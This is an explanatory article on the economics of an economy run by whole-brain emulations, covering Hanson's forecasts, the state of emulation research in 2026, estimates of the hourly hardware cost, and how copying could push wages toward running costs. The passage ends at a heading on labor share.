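# The economics of an economy run by whole-brain emulations

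## What an emulation economy is and how forecasts of it are made

A whole-brain emulation is a running computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. An emulation economy is a hypothetical economy in which copies of such models do most of the work. Nearly all the detailed writing about it goes back to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who calls an emulation an "em".

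*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes how to emulate a brain without fully understanding the mind. Scientists would first learn how each type of small brain unit, such as a synapse, cell or cluster of cells, changes state when signals reach it. Then they would take one brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run a model of the whole collection on a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the assembled model responds to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain, even if its makers don't know why. Hanson compares this to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding how the software works.

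A model can also match a person's outputs without being an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for models that reproduce the causes of behavior inside the brain, and calls a model that reproduces only the behavior a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which writes in the right style but will most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An employer would eventually notice the difference, because jobs keep presenting situations that no record of the worker covers.

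Three properties of emulations drive the economics. The first is that an emulation does a person's work. At first it works in trades where crude artificial eyes and fingers are good enough, such as writing novels and doing mathematics (Hanson's 1994 examples). Later, with better bodies or virtual offices, it works in most others.

An emulation can also be copied like a file, skills included. A technician reads out the state of one emulation and writes it into blank hardware, creating a second worker with the same memories and habits, whose experience diverges from then on. A firm with one good contract lawyer could have a thousand the same day if it could pay for the hardware. The copies descended from one scanned person form a copy family, which Hanson calls a "clan".

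An emulation can run at different speeds, and its speed-up is how many times faster than a biological brain it runs. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) estimates that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, probably over a range from a millionth of human speed to a million times it. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation lives through almost three years in a day, but its hardware also costs about a thousand times as much per hour, so it finishes a job sooner but not more cheaply.

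### Three terms from economics

The forecasts use three textbook ideas. The first is marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. Suppose ten lawyers finish 100 contracts a week, and an eleventh, who shares the same clients and support staff, brings the total to 106. The marginal product of a lawyer is six contracts a week. If each contract earns $500, no firm will pay the eleventh lawyer more than $3,000 a week, and in a competitive market no firm can pay much less, because a rival would offer more. The other ten lawyers are interchangeable with the eleventh, so they earn the same.

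A Malthusian wage is a wage held near subsistence because the number of workers grows whenever pay rises above that level. If farmhands in a valley need two sacks of grain a month to live and raise a family, a better plough might raise their marginal product, the output added by one more worker, from two sacks to three. More children then survive, more people work the same land, and the marginal product falls back to two, leaving the valley with more people and the old wage. This takes generations for humans, but an emulated lawyer can be copied without being raised or trained again. If each copy costs $300 a week to run, somebody can profit by adding copies until the last one brings in only about $300 a week.

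An economy's doubling time is how long its total output takes to double. It equals 0.69 divided by the continuous growth rate, so an economy that grows at 4.6% a year doubles in 15 years. An economy that doubles every month is about 4,100 times as large after a year.

### From Ricardo to *The Age of Em*

The worry about machines and wages is two centuries old. In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, withdrawing his earlier opinion that machines benefit every class. He reasoned that a manufacturer who sets part of the workforce to building a machine may end up with the same profit but less money to hire workers.

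Ricardo's machines still needed people to work beside them. Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* considered the limiting case, a machine that can do whatever its human original could. The essay supposes that human-level AI is so hard to design that people learn to copy a brain first. Its central character is an uploaded contract lawyer who is indifferent to having copies of herself around and agrees to a copy whenever its wages would give it a life worth living. Most uploads might refuse such a deal, but Hanson argues that their refusal would hardly matter, because a few willing lawyers would keep copying themselves until the wage for contract law fell to about the lowest that any one of them would accept. Copies of that one lawyer would then make up a large share of the profession.

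Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) put the idea into a standard growth model. In the model, machines first raise human wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, then lower them by taking over those tasks, while growth speeds up tenfold or more. Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, projected growth from history instead. World output doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 under industry. From the size of such jumps, Hanson projected that another would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. The article names brain emulation as the most likely route to human-level machines within a century.

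*The Age of Em* followed in 2016, and a revised paperback with four new sections and 18% more text came out in 2018. The book expands the earlier example of a single lawyer into a description of a whole society, with chapters on cooling pipes, law, marriage and war.

### How the book makes its forecasts

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap to make, then repeatedly applies standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences, using earlier conclusions to reach later ones, until he has a detailed and consistent scenario. Where a number is uncertain, he uses either the most likely value or a simple one that makes further analysis easier.

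Reasoning about bodies illustrates how these forecasts are made. A faster mind needs a body that can keep pace with it, and shorter limbs complete a movement sooner, so the suitable height shrinks in proportion to the speed-up. In a 1994 essay, Hanson calculated that an emulation running about 260 times faster than a person would suit a human-shaped body about 7 millimeters tall. Under the essay's hardware assumptions, its brain would draw about 16 watts, enough to make it glow in air. Even a critic who finds this unlikely can check how the conclusion follows from an assumption about technology and some ordinary physics.

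In the economic chapters, Hanson assumes as a baseline that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, which lets the number of copies respond to pay. He concedes that strong worldwide coordination could limit copying, but thinks the surveillance required would be hard to manage. He also assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so engineers can make a limited set of useful tweaks to an emulation but cannot redesign it. The workers therefore remain recognizably human, and what economists and psychologists know about people still applies to them.

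The last big assumption concerns ordinary AI, meaning AI that isn't copied from anyone's brain. Based on the field's past rate of progress, Hanson judged that it would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, leaving a long period of high demand for emulated labor. Later events have weakened this assumption more than any of the others. By late 2026 ordinary AI does a good deal of paid mental work, while emulation researchers are still working on worms, fish and flies. The forecasts are still usable as conditional statements about what would follow if copies of people were the cheapest capable workers. Deciding how far to trust the scenario requires assessing all of its linked assumptions together.

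In Hanson's main forecasts, emulations arrive within about a century and displace humans from most jobs. World output doubles every few weeks, and the era lasts a year or two by the calendar. Nearly all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the running cost, which is what it costs to keep one emulation working for an hour at human speed, yet the share of world income that goes to wages rises. Most of those wages go to the thousand most productive copy families. Most of the work is done by short-task copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", that are made for one task and then ended or retired. The typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed, works perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, and is fifty or more in subjective years. Emulations crowd into a few hot, dense cities where cooling pipes fill about half the volume, and their firms are larger and better managed than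 today's. Biological humans live comfortably at the margins.

### Where brain emulation stands in 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They work from connectomes, which are maps of which neurons connect to which, and complete ones exist only for small animals. The worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, has had several, the first in 1986. The largest whole-brain map so far came out in September 2026 and covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) estimates that the map took the equivalent of 44 years of labor. There is no complete mouse connectome. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain.

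Emulating a brain also takes more than a wiring map. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an emulation needs at least the wiring, the hormones and other signals that modulate it, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience, and no existing model of any animal has all of these. Researchers at Fudan University in China made the closest attempt at human scale in 2024, running a model of 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell.

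In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, reported 91% behavior accuracy for a simple neuron model that the company had applied to the fly connectome and connected to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks to food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest in its claims. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes touch and taste signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and sends the result to separate controllers already trained to move the legs like a fly's. The team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, and the model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormonal change.

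It is unclear how much of the lifelike behavior came from the fly's brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues tested this kind of model by attaching a worm's connectome to a fly's body and training a network to translate between them. The hybrid walked very realistically, but its walking reveals nothing about worms or flies. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, acknowledged in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy". The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", and explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. The fly model's lack of learning matters most for an economic forecast, because a worker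 who cannot learn cannot be trained for a job.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, reported estimates of three to eight years for full fly and zebrafish emulations and a few decades for a human one. Schons optimistically guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s, though the human one could come 20 to 50 years later. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) covers the newest large project, which plans to collect data for five years before anyone knows whether its brain model will be useful.

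The emulations expected by these dates may not be the kind Hanson's economy starts with. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, assembled from the data of many brains, and regards copying a particular person's memories and character as a further, more speculative step. Hanson's economy depends on that step from the start, since the first people scanned are supposed to bring their careers with them. If a generic emulation could learn, an employer could still train one and copy the result, so the basic economics would hold, but the economy would start without experienced workers.

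### The order of a forecast

Forecasters of an emulation economy answer a series of questions in order, because most of the answers feed into later ones. They start with the running cost, which depends on how much computing a brain model needs and what that computing costs. The running cost gives the wage floor, the lowest wage at which it still pays to run one more copy. Whether wages fall that far depends on the demand for labor, and in particular on scarce complements, which are inputs such as land, energy or ores that labor needs and that nobody can expand quickly. Forecasters then put these quantities into a growth model in which factories can make workers as well as machines, and check the resulting doubling time against history and against how fast factories can reproduce themselves. Next they work out how the economy is organized, including how to train people whose skills can be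 duplicated, how big firms get, and where the hardware sits. Only then can they say much about what work biological humans lose and what they live on. Finally, they check which of the earlier answers could be wrong without overturning the forecast.

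## Estimating what an hour of emulated work costs

Almost all of an emulation's running cost is computer rental. To estimate the hourly cost, a forecaster multiplies the number of chips one emulation needs by the hourly rent per chip, then adds smaller costs such as backups and a virtual office. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a convenient unit for this calculation. It rents for about $2 an hour, and its general-purpose cores perform 67 trillion operations a second. The result can conveniently be compared with the cost of a human professional whose employer spends $200 an hour on them.

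### Processing

The usual method multiplies the number of parts in the model by the operations needed to update one part and the number of updates per second. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom did this at several levels of biological detail in their *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2008. At a coarse level, the parts are 10¹³ connections between groups of neurons. One operation per connection, 100 times a second, makes 10¹⁵ operations a second. Modeling the electrical behavior of each stretch of neuron takes 10²² operations a second. A much finer model, which tracks where the protein complexes are in every tiny stretch of every neuron, has 10²¹ quantities. Each takes 1,000 operations a million times a second, for a total of 10³⁰ operations a second.

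This range is enormous because nobody knows which biological details a working brain model can leave out, and every level of detail that turns out to matter multiplies the cost. Measurement error accounts for little of it.

Zanichelli and colleagues narrow the problem by estimating the computation needed for two specific models. The simple one treats a neuron as a leaky bucket. Incoming current fills it, some drains away, and at a set level the neuron fires and empties. This takes as few as 4 operations per millisecond. In the more detailed model, each neuron has five compartments with equations for the channels that let ions in and out, and each synapse weakens or strengthens for a few seconds after use. For a human brain, the detailed model needs 3.45 million operations a second for each of 86 billion neurons, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. Each of the 170 trillion synapses needs another 80,000, which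 adds 1.36 × 10¹⁹. The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. At 67 trillion operations a second per H100, that would take 209,000 H100s, which would rent for $418,000 an hour.

The chip count depends heavily on the figure of 67 trillion operations a second, which is the speed of an H100's general-purpose cores. The chip also has special units for multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers, and these reach about 1,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. A brain model would still run mostly on the general-purpose cores, because the brain's wiring is too sparse and irregular to divide into such blocks. Zanichelli and colleagues use that kind of peak figure when they judge the human model to be within reach of Colossus, an xAI cluster that began with 100,000 H100s. At the peak rate the model would need only 14,000 chips, but on the general-purpose cores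 it would need about twice as many as Colossus began with.

Estimates are much lower if a program only has to perform tasks as well as a brain does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) estimates the computing this would need. In a summary for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second is enough. That would take 15 H100s and cost $30 an hour, well below a professional's pay. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma 2026) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ for estimates of this type. The low end counts only the spikes that cross synapses, while higher figures add the processing in a neuron's branches and the slower chemical signals.

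A program can perform as well as a brain without simulating anyone's neurons, so Carlsmith's number is a guess about efficient AI. It applies to emulations only if someone can compress the detailed model of a particular person 14,000-fold and the result is still that person.

The Fudan model described earlier suggests that the estimate is more likely to be too low. Its neurons were simplified, yet its 14,000 graphics processors would have needed 120 hours to simulate one hour of brain activity. At $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $3.4 million, eight times the figure for the detailed model above. Estimates based on counting operations tend to be too low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

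### Memory and the links between chips

The chips must keep the state of every synapse in the model, such as its strength and how recently it was active, in fast memory. At 16 bytes per synapse, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation needs at least 34,000 chips, however little arithmetic they do.

Reading that memory is a worse problem. The detailed model updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, so it must read 27 billion billion bytes a second, and one H100 reads only about 3 trillion. It would therefore need 9 million chips, costing $18 million an hour, and most of their arithmetic units would be idle. Arranging the data so that each chip reuses what it has just read might save a factor of ten. Engineers call this problem the memory wall, and it has been growing for decades. Every two years, according to Zanichelli and colleagues,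 peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips only 1.4-fold.

Nearly all of those updates are unnecessary. A typical neuron fires only a few times a second, and between spikes a synapse drifts back toward rest in a predictable way. An event-driven program leaves the synapse alone until a spike arrives, then calculates the whole drift at once. At one spike a second and about 100 operations per spike, the synapses need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 800 times fewer than before. Neurons are harder to treat this way because their voltages change continuously, so they still need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. About 5,000 H100s could do all of this, and the method also removes the reading problem. Zanichelli and colleagues warn, however, that in large, dense, busy networks the bookkeeping can use up much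 of the saving.

Memory size now determines the number of chips, and a worker needs more than 2.7 petabytes. Neither model includes the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so neither could form a new memory. Adding those changes takes little arithmetic but roughly doubles the data stored for each synapse, which brings the total to 5.4 petabytes, or 68,000 chips. Storing most of the numbers at lower precision reduces it to about 3.6 petabytes. Also deleting the weakest half or so of the synapses reduces it to around 1.6, which fits on 20,000 chips at $40,000 an hour. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves properly after such pruning, and without it an hour costs about $90,000.

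The El Capitan supercomputer in California already has enough fast memory, just over 5.4 petabytes, to hold the unpruned model with learning. Supercomputers of that class typically cost about $600 million, or about $14,000 an hour over five years, before electricity. A rent of $40,000 is therefore believable for a first emulation, if the links between chips are fast enough.

| What determines the number of chips | H100s | Cost per hour | Price halvings needed to reach $200 |
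|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations a second, ignoring memory (Carlsmith) | 15 | $30 | none |
| Memory size, after compression and pruning | 20,000 | $40,000 | 7.6 |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, ignoring memory | 209,000 | $418,000 | 11.0 |
| Reading every synapse at every step | 9 million | $18 million | 16.5 |
| 10²² operations a second, ignoring memory | 149 million | $299 million | 20.5 |

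The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the cost divided by $200, which is the number of times the cost must halve to reach $200. Uncertainty about the cost matters less on this scale, because a thousandfold error adds only about ten halvings. The $30 row can't describe an emulation on these chips, because fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, about one two-thousandth of what the synapse states take up in even the simpler version without learning.

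The links between chips add little to the rent at human speed. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds, and before each step every chip must receive the latest spikes from neurons on other chips. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons. Updating them takes about 11 microseconds at half precision, which leaves most of the step for messages that each take about a microsecond to cross the network. Communication becomes a problem when the emulation runs faster, because each step must finish in less time.

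### Power, cooling and space

Twenty thousand H100s at 700 watts each draw 14 megawatts, which is 700,000 times the 20 watts of a human brain. According to Sharma's figures, cooling and power conversion typically multiply a data center's consumption by 1.2 to 1.5, so the whole installation draws 17 to 21 megawatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $1,500 an hour. That is roughly 4% of the $40,000 rental price, which already includes it.

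Figures for whole data centers lead to much the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, and everything else, including the building, cooling equipment and electricity, makes up the other 40%. If the owner writes off the up-front cost over five years and ignores interest, operating expenses are only about 11% of the annual cost. An emulation that draws 18 megawatts would use about $18,000 worth of the data center's capacity every hour. An employer with enough capital could therefore cut the hourly cost roughly in half by owning the machines instead of renting them.

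### Reversible computing

Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, expects energy's small share of the cost to grow until it matches hardware's share. Erasing a bit gives off at least a certain amount of heat, and ordinary chips erase bits constantly. A gate with two inputs and one output usually loses information, because the output isn't enough to recover both inputs. Once chips get close to the minimum heat per erased bit, engineers can save more energy only by erasing fewer bits.

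A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backward. It calculates an answer, copies the answer out, and then undoes the calculation, which clears its working memory without erasing it. It must also change its voltages gently, since abrupt changes heat the wires. The heat per operation falls in proportion to the speed. At half speed, a chip does half as many operations with half the heat from each, so it uses a quarter of the power. Two half-speed chips therefore match the output of one full-speed chip for half the energy, as Hannah Earley of the startup Vaire Computing explained to FirstPrinciples. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the most promising use is AI, where many processors already work in parallel. A brain model can also be split across many processors.

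Hanson's even split follows from a short calculation. Suppose a processor and its space cost p an hour, and energy and cooling cost qs² an hour when the processor runs at speed s. A unit of output then costs p/s + qs. Running faster spreads the cost of the processor and space over more output but raises the energy and cooling cost per unit. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, at p = qs². If p is $1 and q is $4, a unit costs $5 at either full or quarter speed. At half speed it costs $4, of which $2 is for the processor and space and $2 is for energy and cooling.

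At the best speed, a unit of output costs 2√(pq), so a fourfold fall in the price of hardware only halves the cost of computing unless energy and cooling also get cheaper. Forecasts that extend today's chip-price trend past this point will therefore be too optimistic about emulations. The large cooling bill also affects where emulations live, which is part of the forecast of cities.

Slowing down makes no sense at present prices. Running the 20,000-chip emulation on twice as many chips at half speed would add about $38,000 an hour in hardware costs and save about $750 an hour in electricity. Hanson expected the switch around 2035, which now looks early. The physical limit at room temperature is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erased bits per joule. Sharma takes 10¹² arithmetic operations per joule as a realistic figure for 2026. Even if each operation involves 10,000 gate switches, chips still use about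 35,000 times the minimum energy. As of June 2025, Vaire was working on prototype chips, according to Physics World's *Reversible computing could help solve AI’s looming energy crisis*.

It is also uncertain how much of a worker's thinking could be reversible. In *Reversible Agents*, Hanson (1992) pointed out that the known results cover tasks that take an input, compute and return an output. A worker instead keeps observing, acting and talking to others, and a computer can't undo a conversation on its own. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes emulations coordinating to reverse their messages later, so the saving depends partly on other emulations' hardware.

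### Backups, security and surroundings

An emulation needs backups, because otherwise a hardware fault could kill the worker and destroy the employer's investment. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. At a cloud-storage price of $20 per terabyte a month, keeping one copy of the 2.7-petabyte brain costs about $75 an hour. Saving only the changes would make later copies much smaller, and slower archive storage is cheaper. The $75 is negligible next to $40,000 an hour, but it is more than a third of a professional's $200. If a forecast assumes that processing gets cheap and storage doesn't, storage becomes a significant part of the hourly cost.

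Security is harder to price. A thief who copies an emulation's file has stolen a trained worker, who can then be questioned, tortured or put to work without pay. Most emulations in Hanson's scenario fear this enough to restrict who may run them. An employer who accepts only trusted, guarded machines can't simply rent the cheapest ones, and any extra rent is part of the running cost.

Virtual surroundings are cheap by comparison. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap estimates that a convincing environment for all the senses takes several hundred trillion operations a second, mostly for vision, and that detailed simulated muscles would take about a hundred trillion more. If the total is 600 trillion, nine H100s could supply it for $18 an hour. A plain virtual office would cost less, and colleagues could share it. Background characters as capable as people would be prohibitively expensive,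 because each would need something like an emulated brain.

Rest adds far more to the cost than any of these. Hanson's typical emulation works about twelve hours of each subjective day, so if it runs at full speed the rest of the time, the employer pays for two hours of computing to get one hour of work. Short-task copies mostly avoid this, because the employer copies a worker who has already rested. Hanson thinks using such copies cuts costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever the copy learns is lost.

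### Spreading the cost of a scan

Scanning the original brain is another cost. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the project behind Zanichelli's report, shows the cost of mapping a neuron and its connections falling from about $16,000 in 1986 toward $1 by 2030. At around $1 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost roughly $100 billion.

The scan's cost per hour of work depends on the number of copies. If 1,000 copies each work 4,000 hours a year for ten years, a $100 billion scan adds $2,500 to each hour, before interest. With a million copies, it adds $2.50. But a million copies at 20,000 chips each would need 20 billion H100s. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, one of the largest makers of AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, enough for 100 emulations. The scan therefore adds a lot to the hourly cost of early emulations,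 and becomes a trivial expense only once chips are cheap enough for mass copying.

The scan's cost doesn't raise the wage floor, though, because it is already sunk when an employer decides whether to run one more copy. The employer compares only that copy's output with its running cost. Training is another one-off cost that copies can share, with complications covered in the discussion of careers.

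### Cost and speed

Hanson's claim that cost is proportional to speed depends on the brain being highly parallel. To run an emulation twice as fast, an engineer can divide its neurons among twice as many processors, each with half as much to do. Reversible hardware needn't change this, because a faster mind can use more gates, each running at the same slow speed. On the hardware costed here, though, cost is proportional to speed over a much narrower range than Hanson expects.

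For slow emulations, cost is no longer proportional to speed because of memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* compares two emulations, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs about twice the computing power, but both need the same amount of memory to store their brains. Below some speed, nearly all of the cost is memory, and slowing down further saves almost nothing. Hanson's emulations retire cheaply by running very slowly, but at today's storage prices even a completely paused one costs about $75 an hour, or $650,000 a year, so cheap retirement will require much cheaper storage.

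The 20,000-chip emulation is already in this flat region at human speed. Its memory needs four times as many chips as its arithmetic does, so the employer can use the idle processors to run it several times faster for the same rent. At a speed-up of 5, each step must finish in 20 microseconds. Updating the neurons takes 11 microseconds, which leaves 9 for messages between chips. If this works, an hour of work costs $8,000 instead of $40,000, and that cost must halve 5.3 times, rather than 7.6, to match the professional's.

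At higher speeds, the links between chips become the obstacle. At a speed-up of 10, updating the neurons alone takes longer than the whole step. More chips would help with the arithmetic, but they can't shorten the distance a message travels. At a speed-up of 100, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a single trip across the network. At 1,000, the typical speed in Hanson's economy, a step lasts a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 meters. A designer could relax the limit somewhat, because signals in a real brain take milliseconds to travel between regions, so chips that hold distant regions needn't exchange spikes at every step. Even so, a speed-up of 1,000 requires compact, purpose-built hardware and can't be reached by renting more H100s.

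### How fast the gap could close

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the same trend as a fall of 47% a quarter. If the cost of emulation fell at that rate, 7.6 halvings would take two years and 11 would take three, but the rate for AI may not apply to emulations.

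Most of that fall wouldn't make emulations cheaper. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, AI has been getting cheaper six times as fast as computing has. If that is a ratio of continuous rates, the only reading that also fits their electricity figure, the price of computing falls about 35% a year and halves every 1.6 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes the decline in AI prices to better algorithms and economic forces as well as to hardware. An AI developer can replace a large model with a small one of a completely different design as long as the new one gets the answers right, but an emulation has to keep the algorithm its original's brain used in order to remain that person.

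Better software could still lower the cost, but the $40,000 estimate already includes savings from event-driven updates, lower precision and pruning. A more radical option is to train a compact network to imitate the emulation. The network might imitate the next few seconds of behavior well, but it is much less clear that it would learn, remember and change over the years as the original would. An employer who needs only good answers could buy ordinary AI, whose price is falling faster.

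If costs halve every 1.6 years, an emulation that costs $40,000 an hour will reach $200 in about 12 years, and one that costs $418,000 will take about 18. Either would take another four or five years to match a worker who costs $30 an hour. The 2008 roadmap is a good reason not to assume a faster decline. Its optimistic projection, based on supercomputer prices, was that $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019. El Capitan, which reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ in 2024, belongs to a class of machines that cost about $600 million. The roadmap's cautious projection, based on ordinary computers, was that $1 million would buy that much computing by 2042, which could still happen.

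The price of memory may fall more slowly than the price of arithmetic. El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory, which is one doubling every 2.2 years. If the price of memory halves no faster than once every 2.2 years, the $40,000 emulation takes 17 years to match the professional instead of 12. Memory also limits large AI models, which gives chipmakers a strong reason to improve it, and there are signs of progress. Sharma notes that Nvidia's 2026 chip reads its memory at 22 terabytes a second, against 8 for the 2024 model, an increase well above the long-run trend. However, this is an improvement in memory speed, and the $40,000 estimate depends on memory size.

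These periods all end between about 2038 and 2045. Schons's optimistic guess for the first human emulation is the late 2040s. If an event-driven model with a few compartments per neuron is detailed enough, hardware could be cheap enough by then for emulations to compete with well-paid professionals. If an emulation needs 10²² operations a second, hardware will not be cheap enough until about 2060, and the first emulations will be used for scientific research because they will be too expensive for employers.

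## Deriving the wage from the cost of a copy

Suppose chips have become cheap enough that running an emulation at human speed costs $10 an hour, or $240 a day, while contract lawyers still earn $200 an hour. Somebody then offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer, as in Hanson's 1994 essay. The lawyer will keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy will start from scratch. She agrees as long as she expects the copy to find its life worth living.

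Suppose the lawyer could enjoy life as long as she worked no more than 12 hours in every 24. Her copy would have to cover a whole day's running cost with 12 hours of pay, which takes $20 an hour. At $200 an hour, it can do that easily. It could also borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages instead of paying rent. She agrees to be copied, and so does the copy when it gets the same offer, since it has her opinions. More copies mean more lawyers competing for clients, so the wage falls until it reaches $20, when she and all her copies start refusing the offer.

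A human lawyer willing to work for $20 an hour would have no such effect, because she could fill only one job. Clients who needed a thousand lawyers would still have to pay enough to attract the thousandth. Copies of the emulated lawyer can fill all thousand jobs. In Hanson's example, the profession grows even though many of the original lawyers lose their work.

The argument also applies to trades in which no emulation has experience. If the wage in such a trade is high enough to cover the cost of learning it, somebody will lend a copy the money to learn it.

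### Why the least demanding workers set the wage

Now suppose there are three equally good emulated lawyers, who are willing to work at most 6, 8 and 12 hours a day. To cover the cost of a copy, they need $40, $30 and $20 an hour respectively. Above $40, all three copy themselves. Below $40 the first stops, below $30 the second stops, and the third keeps copying until the wage falls to $20. Average working hours rise because the lawyer who was already willing to work the longest makes the most copies, not because anyone's preferences change.

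Hanson notes that the wage that matters is pay per unit of product, so a low hourly wage isn't enough. A lawyer who needs $30 an hour and drafts two contracts in that time charges $15 a contract, which undercuts a colleague who needs $20 an hour and drafts one. Selection favors people who are both very good at the job and willing to do it for little.

Competition also favors emulations who are willing to let their copies end. Suppose the lawyer who works 12 hours a day wakes up rested and makes nine copies for short tasks. All ten work for 12 hours, then the nine copies end and she rests for 12 hours. This gives 120 hours of work for 132 hours of running time, so at $10 per running hour, each hour of work costs $11. A lawyer who regards each ended copy as a death won't do this, and she can't match the price. Hanson expects selection to favor people who see the end of a copy as something like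 forgetting a party because they were drunk.

Investors who finance copies want their loans repaid, so they look for capable people with modest and adaptable wants. This search selects such people faster than competition alone would.

The essay describes two limits at which wages could stop falling. At a values limit, almost no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the current wage. At a subsistence limit, a lower standard of living would reduce output by more than it saved. If the lawyer worked 16 hours a day instead of 12, an hour of her work would cost $15 instead of $20. But if tiredness cut her hourly output by 30%, the same amount of work would cost $21.43, and the employer would be better off letting her rest. Hanson thinks the values limit will give way first, because selection keeps changing which emulations' values count. He doesn't expect emulations to become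 as poor as possible, though. Those who copy themselves because they like company become numerous for a while and then run out of money. The long-run winners spend on whatever brings the best financial return, including leisure that makes them work better.

### What fills the factor of four

By 2016 Hanson expected almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities, once scans of 1,000 people were competing for jobs and there were 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. If running an emulation cost $10, for example, its wage would be no more than about $40. In his book, the estimate requires that enough emulations be willing to copy themselves into new jobs and that they not have organized to avoid competing with each other.

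In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that a job's wage equals the cost of the hardware, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job.

If an emulation costs $10 per subjective hour to run and works half the day, each hour of work costs $20, because the emulation also runs while it rests. The amount training adds depends on how many copies share its cost. Ten subjective years of training cost about $877,000 in running costs alone, which adds about $22 to each hour of work if a single copy then works 40,000 hours, or about two cents if a thousand copies each do.

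The extra payoff exists because competitors are never quite equal. If the best copy family for a job is 15% more productive than the runner-up, it can charge up to 15% more before employers switch. A larger pool of candidates narrows that lead, but only slowly. Suppose ability follows a bell curve on which each standard deviation multiplies output by 1.65. The best of ten people is then typically about 31% more productive than the second best, and the best of 1,000 about 15%. A rival family also has to pay for its own training, and it won't if it expects the wage to drop to the running cost as soon as it enters the market, which matters most in small specialties.

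These figures imply a wage of about $23 in a common job and about $42 in a job with room for only one worker, before the specialist charges any premium. Hanson's factor of four is therefore a reasonable upper limit for work that many copies share, but probably too low for rare specialties. The factor doesn't depend much on there being exactly 1,000 scans.

Most of today's pay differences between occupations would disappear. A brilliant emulation costs no more to copy than a mediocre one, so brilliance would no longer be scarce and only training would still earn extra pay. Employers who now limit their use of lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

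The claim is about the ratio of the wage to the running cost, not the wage in dollars. If the running cost were still $200 an hour, a wage within a factor of four of it could be as high as $800 an hour. An emulation earning that much would count as a Malthusian worker even though it was paid more than nearly every human.

### Low pay and a rising labor share

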